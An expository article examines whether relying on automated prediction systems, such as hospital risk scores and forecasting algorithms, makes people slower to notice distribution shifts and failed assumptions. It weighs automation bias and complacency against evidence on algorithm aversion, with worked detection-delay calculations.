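# Reliance on automated predictions and noticing when their background assumptions fail

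## Predictions, their background assumptions and what counts as noticing a failure

A prediction system is a statistical model, algorithm or AI model whose forecasts, scores or advice people use to make decisions. Doctors use such systems to identify patients at risk, and banks use them to set interest rates on loans. Developers fit the system to records of past cases, so its predictions are accurate only under certain conditions. For example, new cases have to resemble the old ones, and instruments have to measure what they measured before. A background assumption is a condition of this kind that the system does not check. When a background assumption fails, the system keeps producing predictions in the same form, and its users have to notice that something is wrong. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) disagree about whether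 relying on the predictions makes people slower to notice.

Suppose a hospital's medical wards have a risk score that developers built from 40,000 past admissions. The score uses a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, diagnoses and blood tests to estimate the chance that the patient will die or need intensive care within two days. At 20% or above, a flag appears on the nurses' screen. One input is whether a blood test detects troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Two years later, the hospital takes over the patients of a nearby clinic for the elderly, and its laboratory replaces the troponin test with a more sensitive one, which picks up traces in many people who are in no immediate danger. The screen looks the same as before, but of every 100 patients with a score near 20%, only 10 now deteriorate, down from 20. Some of the very old patients also deteriorate without being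 flagged, because the 40,000 admissions included few people like them.

This hospital is invented, but a similar case occurred at the University of Michigan Hospital in April 2020. The hospital had to switch off a widely used alerting model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the pandemic, which had changed the hospital's patients and, as a result, the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

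### Four kinds of background assumption

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the cases it is now used on. Most background assumptions amount to assuming that some shift of this sort has not occurred, and they fall into four kinds.

The most familiar assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones. In the invented hospital, this assumption fails when the elderly patients arrive. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, stays the same. A formula that captured P(Y|X) perfectly would still give correct probabilities. But developers work from finite data, and the fit is usually poorest where the data were thin. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset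 Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* lists an algorithm for forecasting the course of rheumatoid arthritis that was developed with data from a university hospital. Its score on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.91 to 0.74 in a public hospital that serves poorer patients.

The link between inputs and outcome also has to stay the same. If the hospital adopts a better treatment for pneumonia, the same age and pulse carry less risk than before. Butler and colleagues call this concept shift. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, seems to have been affected by it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted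 risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The patients had changed too, so better care is probably not the whole explanation. EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, so a surgeon who used it only to judge which of two patients was at higher risk would have noticed nothing wrong, even though it now overstated the risk nearly threefold.

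A system also depends on its inputs being measured in the same way, and the new troponin test breaks that assumption. Real laboratories have made the same switch. Older troponin tests were positive almost only during a heart attack, while newer ones are positive in a variety of conditions. Such changes can be very hard for staff on a ward to notice. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues also describes a model of deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data-management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Even more precise measurement can make predictions less accurate. According to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, predicted risks are too extreme when inputs are noisier than those used to develop the model, and too close to the average when inputs are more precise.

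Finally, a prediction may assume that people won't respond to it in ways that change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews research on cases where they do, which is known as performative prediction. If a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges extra follow-up that keeps the patient at home, the prediction looks wrong because it helped prevent the readmission. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient then dies, the prediction looks right whatever the patient's chances were with treatment. Such self-fulfilling predictions don't produce a run of visible errors, so even someone who checks every outcome may not notice that the assumption has failed.

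The cause of a real failure is seldom obvious, so someone can be right that a system has gone wrong but mistaken about why. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes for more than five million people to estimate their chance of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,288 more false positives. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use and several laboratory values, but refitting the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift. The outcome had also become rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, while the score still flagged a tenth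 of them. On those figures, the rarer outcome accounts for nearly all of the fall in the top tenth. Butler and colleagues warn that quite different causes can leave the same statistical trace and need different repairs.

### Isolated errors and failed assumptions

A prediction can turn out badly for one patient even when every background assumption holds. About 80 in 100 patients with a risk score of 20% should stay well, so a flagged patient who goes home is little evidence against the score. If a patient with a score of 3% chokes on lunch and ends up in intensive care, that is an isolated error with no bearing on the next patient.

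The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a fact that overrides a good formula in a single case. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. It makes sense to drop the prediction, though the formula still works as well as before for other professors and will work for this one again once the leg has healed. Meehl and later colleagues also warned that people who are free to override a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none.

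If the town's only cinema closes, the formula is wrong about every professor, in the same direction, every night. This is an assumption failure, in which a background assumption stops holding, accuracy falls over a whole class of cases, and the errors become systematic.

Spotting a broken leg takes knowledge of one person, while spotting the closed cinema takes either a comparison across many cases or outside news, such as from someone who has walked past the locked doors. On the ward, a nurse might keep a rough tally of flagged patients and how they fared, which requires outcome feedback (learning afterwards whether a prediction was right). Or the nurse might read the laboratory's notice about the new test and immediately think of the score, before it has given a wrong prediction for any patient. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians both to note when predictions differ from their own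 judgment and to report changes in how the hospital collects its data.

### Seeing, concluding and acting

"Noticing" can mean three things that studies often merge: seeing an anomaly, concluding that an assumption has failed, and acting on that conclusion. For example, a nurse sees that several patients flagged by a predictive score look well. Some weeks later, the nurse decides that the score has been running high since the spring and concludes that one of its assumptions has failed. The nurse then stops calling the doctor for every flag, or phones the people who maintain the score.

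Each of these steps can occur without the next. The nurse may put the healthy-looking patients down to luck. A nurse who is sure that the score is broken may still obey it because hospital rules require it, and a nurse who is merely tired of alerts may ignore them without having any view about the score. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999), who studied 52 incidents and interviewed surgeons and wildland firefighters, define problem detection as the process by which people first become worried that events are heading somewhere that may call for action. Detection in this sense is close to seeing an anomaly and does not require a conclusion about its cause. Many experiments on AI advice instead measure whether people follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments and separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because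 people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An experimenter who records only behaviour may therefore conclude that people noticed a failure later than they did, or that they noticed one when they had not.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between an assumption failing and a person noticing. The natural endpoint is when the person concludes that something general has changed. A passing surprise is too early to count as noticing, and a change in behaviour may depend on rules and workload as much as on belief.

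### Delay and false alarms

Detection delay is meaningful only alongside the rate of false alarms, which are reports that an assumption has failed when it has not. A nurse who reported that the score had failed after every surprising patient would have almost no detection delay, but those reports would be useless.

Statisticians who design automatic monitors face the same trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a stream of random numbers whose average rises at the 500th observation, by too little to see by eye. The algorithm accumulates evidence of a change and sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would detect the change sooner, but it also causes a false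 alarm at observation 112.

The ward faces a similar difficulty. Of 50 patients with scores near 20%, about 10 should deteriorate if nothing has changed, and about 5 if the new test has halved the true risk. But chance alone will produce 5 or fewer about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Xie and colleagues give a formula for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

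$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}$$

Here α is the rate of false alarms and D is the average weight of evidence from each case after the change. For a risk that drops from 20% to 10%, D = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.037. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays detection by roughly 60 more patients, even for an ideal monitor that has the old and new risks in advance and receives every outcome immediately, advantages that nurses lack.

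People who see only the outcomes cannot avoid some delay in noticing a failure, and a long delay is not by itself a sign of over-dependence. A comparison between two groups must also include their false alarms. If the group with a prediction system reports a failure later but raises fewer false alarms, its members may just be more cautious.

### Reliance and the errors that go with it

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the system's output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the system's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. If the score flags 50 patients for whom the nurse would not have called a doctor, and the nurse then calls one for 40 of them, the level is 0.8.

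Over-reliance is following the output more than its accuracy on the case warrants. Most experiments use a cruder definition, also adopted by Raees and Papangelis, in which a person over-relies by accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. If the score is right in nine of ten disagreements and nobody can tell which nine, following it every time is the best policy, but the tenth case still counts as over-reliance under this definition. Guo and colleagues instead compare the person's reliance level with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Their benchmark suits a changing world better, but a person can start to over-rely under it without changing their behavior. For example, the rational level may drop when the laboratory changes its test, and a nurse who stays at 0.8 then over-relies. A rise in measured over-reliance after an assumption failure is therefore partly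 a matter of definition and need not mean that anyone became careless.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over available contrary information. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and found them in experts as well as beginners. They link automation bias to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when staff fail to respond to a very old patient who has a low score but grows confused and breathless. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite contrary information, as when a doctor treats a flagged patient for a heart attack although the examination and the heart tracing are normal.

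Both mistakes concern single cases and can happen even when every background assumption holds, because a sound system is still sometimes wrong. They become more frequent after an assumption fails because there are more wrong outputs to follow. Counting them does not measure the detection delay, because a doctor could avoid every commission error by examining each patient afresh and never realise that the score had drifted.

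### The question and three answers

Testing whether detection delay is longer with the prediction system than without it, at a comparable rate of false alarms, requires an unaided control, a comparison group that does the same task without the system. Unaided nurses have no score that could fail, but their own expectations rest on similar assumptions, for example that a positive troponin test indicates heart damage. A fair study compares when nurses in each group realise that a positive test no longer means what it did. This comparison does not work when the prediction itself causes the failure, because the change would not have happened without the score.

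One view is that reliance makes people slower to notice a failure, because those who have a system give less attention to the underlying evidence, as Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model implies. A second view is that people react quickly, even too quickly. Many show algorithm aversion, abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err even though it still gives the better forecasts. A third view is that people without a system notice change no sooner, so a long delay reflects the difficulty of the task rather than the presence of the system.

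## The case that reliance slows the noticing of failed assumptions

The worry that reliance makes people worse at noticing failure is older than machine learning. Its best-known statement, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns process plants where computers had taken over operators' manual work. Bainbridge observed that designers who set out to eliminate the unreliable human still left the human every task they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system and noticing when it went wrong. She thought people were badly placed to do this because engineers had installed the computer to do the job better than the operator, yet expected the operator to judge whether it was doing the job properly.

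Bainbridge wrote about machines that control a physical process, but later research extends the worry to decision aids. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In this model, attention depends on the person, the situation and the system, which interact over time. When people monitor the automation less and nothing bad happens, they monitor it even less, but experiencing a failure leads them to monitor it more.

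People who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, over-reliant or reluctant to challenge it. Philosophers who write about machine learning call this "the control problem". It is worst with systems that are very good but not perfect, because frequent mistakes keep people alert and a system that almost never makes mistakes needs little supervision.

### The argument in steps

Applied to predictions, the argument runs as follows.

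1. An organisation adopts a prediction system because it predicts better than the staff do, and for a long time most of its predictions are right.
2. The staff have other work, and they give their attention to the tasks that seem to need it. They check fewer and fewer of the predictions.
3. Since an answer is already on the screen, they stop working out their own and have nothing to compare it with.
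4. A background assumption fails. The staff see only some of the resulting errors, and these look like the errors that a sound system makes anyway. The system's good record gives them a reason to put the errors down to chance.
5. Meanwhile, the knowledge they would need to recognise the failure fades because they do not use it.
6. The system came without a list of the conditions it depends on, so the staff do not know what to watch for.
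7. People who did the task themselves would have gone on looking, estimating and practising. They would therefore have noticed the change sooner, without raising more false alarms.

### Whether data-driven prediction is a special case

Only the missing list of conditions is specific to systems fitted to data. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott, 2017) gives the example of a Newtonian model of a cannonball dropped from a tower. The model treats the ball as a point and air resistance as negligible. Anyone who knows this can tell, without testing one, that the model will do badly for a feather. A pattern fitted to the recorded fall times of 10,000 cannonballs might be just as accurate, but it would include no stated assumption about air.

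Some advocates of data-driven science regard this as an advantage. *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* describes their hope for "theory-free" models, which need not specify any lawlike relation between inputs and outcome. It disagrees with them, arguing that people need some knowledge of causes and laws before they can rely on a correlation, because otherwise they cannot tell a real regularity from a coincidence.

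A forecast depends on its background conditions even when nobody has written them down. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) identify two assumptions that people seldom state when forecasting from data alone: similar situations lead to similar outcomes, and a system will continue to behave as it has before. They also cite the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who held that treating two events as repetitions of the same thing is an assumption the modeller ought to declare. Kay (2014), in *How big data lets us see a little further into the unknown*, calls the requirement "stationarity of underlying structure" and says that only some physical processes meet it.

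Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, relied on a stable relation between being ill and searching. According to Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting*, Google seems to have started suggesting related terms in 2011 to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". The change was sensible for a search engine, but it produced more health searches, so the system overestimated flu.

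Standard testing often misses such a dependence. Developers usually cross-validate a model by fitting it to one part of the data and testing it on another, but both parts come from the same source. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, a cross-validated model can still fail on new data, often because of a distribution shift.

Hosni and Vulpiani use weather forecasting to show how quickly similarity to the past runs out. The simplest method that uses only data is to find a past day whose weather was close to today's and to predict whatever followed it. A result by the mathematician Mark Kac says how long a record this requires. If the weather has *d* dimensions that matter, and the match has to be within a fraction ε in each, the average wait for a match grows as

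$$T \sim \varepsilon^{-d}$$

A 5% match in ten dimensions takes a record of about 20^10, or ten trillion, time steps. In a simplified climate model, a match within 1% took a record of about a hundred observations when the effective dimension was 3.1, and at least a billion when it was 6.6. Tides, by contrast, can be predicted from their history alone because they involve few dimensions. Meteorologists succeeded instead with equations for the movement of air that left out fast waves irrelevant to the weather.

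When a risk score uses dozens of inputs, almost every patient differs from all earlier patients in some combination of them, so a nurse cannot treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign. Developers make up for the lack of close matches by assuming a fairly simple relation between the inputs and the outcome. The predictions then also depend on this assumption, which users do not see.

More data does not reliably improve predictions. *Big data and prediction* (Northcott, 2019) examined forecasts of elections, the weather, GDP and the results of policies suggested by economic experiments, and found that big-data methods improved them only a little or not at all. This is evidence about accuracy, however, and a method can be inaccurate in ways its users easily notice.

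A critic can reply that theories also rest on hidden assumptions. Hendry, in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, points out that most well-known theorems about forecasting fail when an economy changes suddenly and unexpectedly. Even a forecast from a correctly specified causal model can then be biased. Northcott makes a similar point about models that predict US presidential elections from "fundamentals" such as economic growth and incumbency. Researchers have good data on fewer than 20 elections, and a model that fits them all may still fail if the political environment changes.

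Northcott defends purely predictive methods for problems of this kind, including opinion polling. Polling firms reweight their samples according to who they expect to vote, and this reweighting led to the polling errors in the British general elections of 2015 and 2017. But pollsters knew they were making an assumption about turnout and could argue about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* reports a more general proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch to work out the theoretical assumptions under which induction from large datasets succeeds.

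The critic seems to be largely right. Noticing a failed assumption depends on whether the people who use a prediction know the conditions under which it holds, and a nurse may know as little about the assumptions of a physiological model as about those of a fitted score. Developers can more easily leave these conditions unstated when they fit a model to data, but they can still state them.

### Fewer checks

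Bainbridge's evidence on checking came partly from vigilance studies, in which even highly motivated people could watch a display where little happened for no more than about half an hour. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

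The attentional model fits a ward better than a comparison with a quiet control room does. Nurses see their patients all day, but a nurse with eight patients and a queue of medicines to give has good reason not to check a dependable score.

The cost of checking less can be calculated. Suppose that a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and that an ideal observer wants evidence of 20 to 1 that it has fallen. The average weight of evidence from each checked case is

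$$D = 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.044$$

The observer therefore needs about ln(20)/D, or 67, checked cases. If people check only a share *c* of all cases, the number that pass before the evidence is sufficient is

$$N \approx \frac{\ln 20}{c\,D}$$

If they check one case in ten, about 675 cases pass before the checks reveal the fall, and if they check one in fifty, about 3,400 do. On a ward with 20 predictions a day, they would find the fall in three or four days if they checked every case, in about five weeks if they checked a tenth, and in more than five months if they checked a fiftieth.

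This calculation assumes that the observer knows when the change happened and starts counting cases from there. Real observers have to allow for many possible starting points, so they need more cases or raise more false alarms. The calculation also assumes that people pick cases to check at random and that each check settles whether the prediction was right.

People notice a large failure sooner. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, they need to check only six cases on average to detect the drop, so about 60 cases pass first if they check one in ten. A low rate of checking therefore does the most harm when the deterioration is moderate.

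People may also get more out of each check than the formula allows, because they can choose the cases that look odd. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that specialists in the field tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, when it is an indispensable asset. For example, a nurse who departs from routine to look in on a patient with a low score makes a check that no procedure requires. People also don't always stop checking when they get an aid. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

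Finally, some outcomes become known without anyone checking. If a flagged patient is eating breakfast the next morning, the ward staff can see it. Checking less should delay detection mainly where the outcome becomes known late, only in another department, or not at all. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### No independent estimate

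A person can suspect a prediction before the outcome is known only if they have another estimate to compare it with. Bainbridge thought that operators in manual control had one, because they carried in their heads predictions and decisions about the process that they had worked out from the raw readings. This mental picture took time to build, and some operators came to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who had only been watching the automatic system would have to take over without having built one.

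A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 5% and then sees a score of 25% has a discrepancy to explain. If the doctor sees the score first, they may just look for reasons why the risk is high, and they can usually find some.

The effect on detection can be large. Suppose that people who see the system's answer first accept half of its wrong predictions as right, even when they check. When the true error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the errors they notice rise from 5% to 10% of checked cases. D falls to about 0.021, and an ideal observer needs 145 checked cases instead of 67 to detect the change. If people also check only one case in ten, the two effects multiply, and about 1,450 cases pass before detection.

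People who form their own estimates also need some reason to trust them. Bainbridge asked which decision an operator should accept when the computer is there because human judgment is inadequate, and concluded that the monitor's task was impossible. That conclusion is too strong when the task is to notice a failed assumption, because a doctor who is less accurate than the score overall can still notice that the two now disagree much more often than they did last year.

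The estimate also has to rest on different assumptions from the score. In the invented hospital, a doctor who learned medicine with the old troponin test would be alarmed by the same harmless traces that raise the score, so the doctor's estimate would agree with the score and both would be wrong. Comparing polls can reveal a difference in method, as with the "house effects" Northcott describes, in which one firm's results consistently favour a candidate relative to the industry average. But if every firm makes the same mistake about turnout, the polls will agree and miss the result.

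### Anomalies that look like noise

Errors caused by a failed assumption are hard to distinguish from bad luck. Even a system that is still right 90% of the time will make two or more errors in about a quarter of all runs of ten predictions.

Bainbridge described a related problem in process control, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Most prediction systems do not compensate for faults, but their failures are not obvious either, because their output looks the same after an assumption fails.

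A long good record makes people slower to reinterpret such errors, and this can be entirely rational. A standard rule for revising an estimate of a system's accuracy is

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{S \cdot p + \text{successes}}{S + \text{trials}}$$

Here *p* is the accuracy a person expects at the start, and *S* is the weight of that expectation, measured in cases. Suppose *p* is 90% and the system then gets only 10 of 20 new cases right. With *S* = 10, the person's estimate falls to (9 + 10)/30, or 63%. With *S* = 200, it falls only to (180 + 10)/220, or 86%. If the system keeps getting half the cases right, the estimate reaches 75% after 6 new cases for a person with the short record (*S* = 10) and after 120 for a person with the long one (*S* = 200), counting from the first new case.

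Both people have done the arithmetic correctly. If the old and new cases are alike, 200 past cases should outweigh 20 recent ones. The mistake is assuming that they are alike, which is the same background assumption that has just failed for the system.

People can notice a failure sooner by giving less weight to old cases, but they then also react more to bad luck. A system that is still 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. Sixteen successes would lower the estimated accuracy from 90% to 83% if the old cases are given the weight of 10 cases (S = 10), and to 89% if they are given the weight of 200 (S = 200).

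This argument may apply just as well to people who don't have a system. An experienced doctor also has a long record of being right, and may be just as slow to doubt their own judgment. The difference may be that a prediction system often comes with a published accuracy figure based on a very large sample. With S = 40,000, even 1,000 new cases at 50% accuracy would leave the estimate at 89%. Probably nobody does this calculation, but a manager who answers complaints from the ward by citing the original validation study is reasoning in much the same way.

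### Lost skill and knowledge

Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The people who supervised the automated plants of the time had mostly run them by hand before, and there was some concern that the plants depended on skills that later operators would not have.

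Loss of skill also makes problems harder to interpret. Bainbridge noted that when an out-of-practice operator takes over and the process goes wrong, the operator has trouble telling whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged their own action. A doctor who has followed a score for five years and now disagrees with it has a similar problem, because the disagreement could mean that the score has failed or that the doctor is rusty.

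People get less practice at a task when the automated system doing it rarely needs them to intervene. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training. That training would have to be in the task itself, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

This mechanism is plausible, and there is some evidence that doctors who used AI in colonoscopies lost skill. But noticing that a system has begun to do a task badly is a different ability from doing the task well. A nurse who can no longer estimate a patient's risk unaided may still read the laboratory's notice and realise what it means for the score. Skills also take months or years to fade, so an hour-long experiment cannot test this part of the argument.

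### Predictions and the weakest step

If the argument is right, people who use a prediction system should take longer to notice a failed assumption than people who don't, when both groups raise false alarms at the same rate. The gap should be widest when the system has a long good record, the failure is moderate and the users are busy with other tasks. It should be small when accuracy collapses, because a handful of cases would reveal the problem. It should grow over years of use, as users' skills fade, and narrow if users write down their own estimate before seeing the system's or promptly learn every outcome.

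The weakest step is the claim that people without the system would have noticed sooner. The four mechanisms explain why people who rely on a system fall short of an ideal observer, but unaided people fall short of one too. Bainbridge conceded in a parenthesis that people who run a plant by hand spot trouble in the readings they need for the job, but may do no better with other readings than people who monitor an automated plant. Background assumptions often concern something outside the readings people need. For example, nurses who had never had a risk score would also have had no particular reason to ask how the laboratory measures troponin.

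A system may make a failure easier to detect because it records a prediction for every patient, which someone can compare with the outcome, while unaided judgments often go unrecorded. Whether the loss of attention outweighs this advantage is an empirical question.

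## The case that people react quickly to failing algorithms

Experiments on forecasting often find that many people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even when it still forecasts better than a person would. This algorithm aversion conflicts with the argument that reliance makes people slower to notice failures, which assumes that they keep trusting a system while it goes wrong. If people generally react this way, users of prediction systems should notice a failure quickly, and the bigger risk is that they abandon systems that work.

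According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use "algorithm aversion" only for the rejection of an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any disapproval of algorithms. Only the narrower sense matters here, because a general dislike of algorithms does not show how people respond when one fails.

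### Giving up the better forecaster

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

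The experimenters divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how the student had really done. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third saw both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, gives these counts:

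| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

The model was the better choice for every group, and on average would have earned participants $1.78, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own errors did not discourage people from relying on their own judgment in the same way.

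The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it. The effect was weaker, but still present, when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. One possible reason is that participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Someone who thinks an algorithm cannot learn will expect it to repeat an error that they would forgive in a person as a lapse.

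### Errors count for more than successes

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tracked people's trust over a longer period of work. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid identified the fault and proposed a repair, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The other half saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones until the end of the session. The aid then gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

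The early error cut trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. At the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early error looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. This extra checking continued even as trust recovered.

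Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found the same asymmetry with an aid that erred often. Their 75 participants looked at a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures they had seen before. An aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended one of the two, and participants could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by only 1.2 to 1.9 after a right one.

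This looks like overreaction, but a perfectly rational learner would show the same pattern. Under the standard rule for revising an estimate of accuracy, one success raises the estimate *p* in proportion to 1 − *p*, and one error lowers it in proportion to *p*. So

$$\frac{\text{effect of an error}}{\text{effect of a success}} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who expects 90% accuracy should react nine times as strongly to an error as to a success. Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment reacted about three times as strongly, which would be right for someone who expected 75% accuracy. By the same formula, someone who expects 95% accuracy should need 19 successes to make up for one error, which is close to what Manzey and colleagues observed. The comparison is loose because trust ratings are not estimates of accuracy, but neither experiment gives much reason to think that people react to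 errors more strongly than they should. By the last trial of the picture experiment, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so people had distinguished better aids from worse ones fairly well.

### How a visible error could shorten the delay

People who respond to an error by checking more should detect a failed assumption sooner. In the earlier example of a system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, an ideal observer who checks one case in ten needs about 675 cases to detect the fall. If the observer instead starts checking every case after catching one wrong prediction, they will catch that first error after 50 cases on average and then need about 67 more, or roughly 120 in total.

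Ordinary errors may also be frequent enough to keep people alert. While the system is still 90% accurate, someone who checks one case in ten catches an error about once every 100 cases.

This works only if people keep count of what their checks reveal. If they go by their feeling of trust, they could miss a good deal. A person who loses three points of trust for each error and gains one for each success will trust a system more and more as long as it is right over three-quarters of the time. If accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, that person's trust keeps growing, only more slowly. If it drops to 50%, trust falls by about a point per case. I.e. a collapse would register, and a moderate fall would not. (This treats the steps as constant, which is a simplification, though Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in their size between the more and less reliable aids.)

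### Trust before any feedback

In Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, nearly two-thirds of people chose the model. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found this initial willingness to use an algorithm in several tasks. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving the advice "163 pounds". They moved 45% of the way towards that number if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In the airline task, 88% preferred to bet on an algorithm rather than on another participant, and 66% preferred it to themselves. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of one of these experiments, the researchers on average expected people to favour human advice.

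Seventy professionals in US national security were an exception. They gave little weight to advice of any kind, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public.

None of these participants had seen how accurate the algorithm was, so the results do not contradict those on aversion, as Logg and colleagues point out. People seem to trust algorithms a good deal at first and lose that trust when they see errors. Their initial trust affects how long they take to detect a failure as much as the loss of trust does. Some financial and political forecasts cannot be checked for years, and during that time users see no errors that could lower their trust.

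### Trust after bad advice

An experiment on flood forecasts is harder to reconcile with algorithm aversion. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked participants to decide in each of ten rounds how high to stack sandbags along a river. Participants predicted the water level, saw advice from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their prediction and then learned the actual level. Both groups received the same advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good after that. Anyone who followed it in the first round lost 30% of their starting money.

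The algorithm did not lose more influence than the expert after the bad advice. From the second round to the tenth, reliance on the algorithm grew by about 0.3 more than reliance on the expert, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The study had only 87 participants, and the evidence for the later growth is not strong. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which would have helped them recognise the first forecast as an outlier.

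The way people had to choose may explain part of the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one forecaster for all ten students, while the flood experiment let them adjust how much they relied on the advice each time. Someone who had lost a little confidence in the model might abandon it in the first study but rely on it only slightly less in the second.

Growing reliance was also the right response here, since the bad forecast was an isolated error and the later ones were good. But the experiment cannot show whether the participants would have noticed a lasting failure, because the advice never got worse again.

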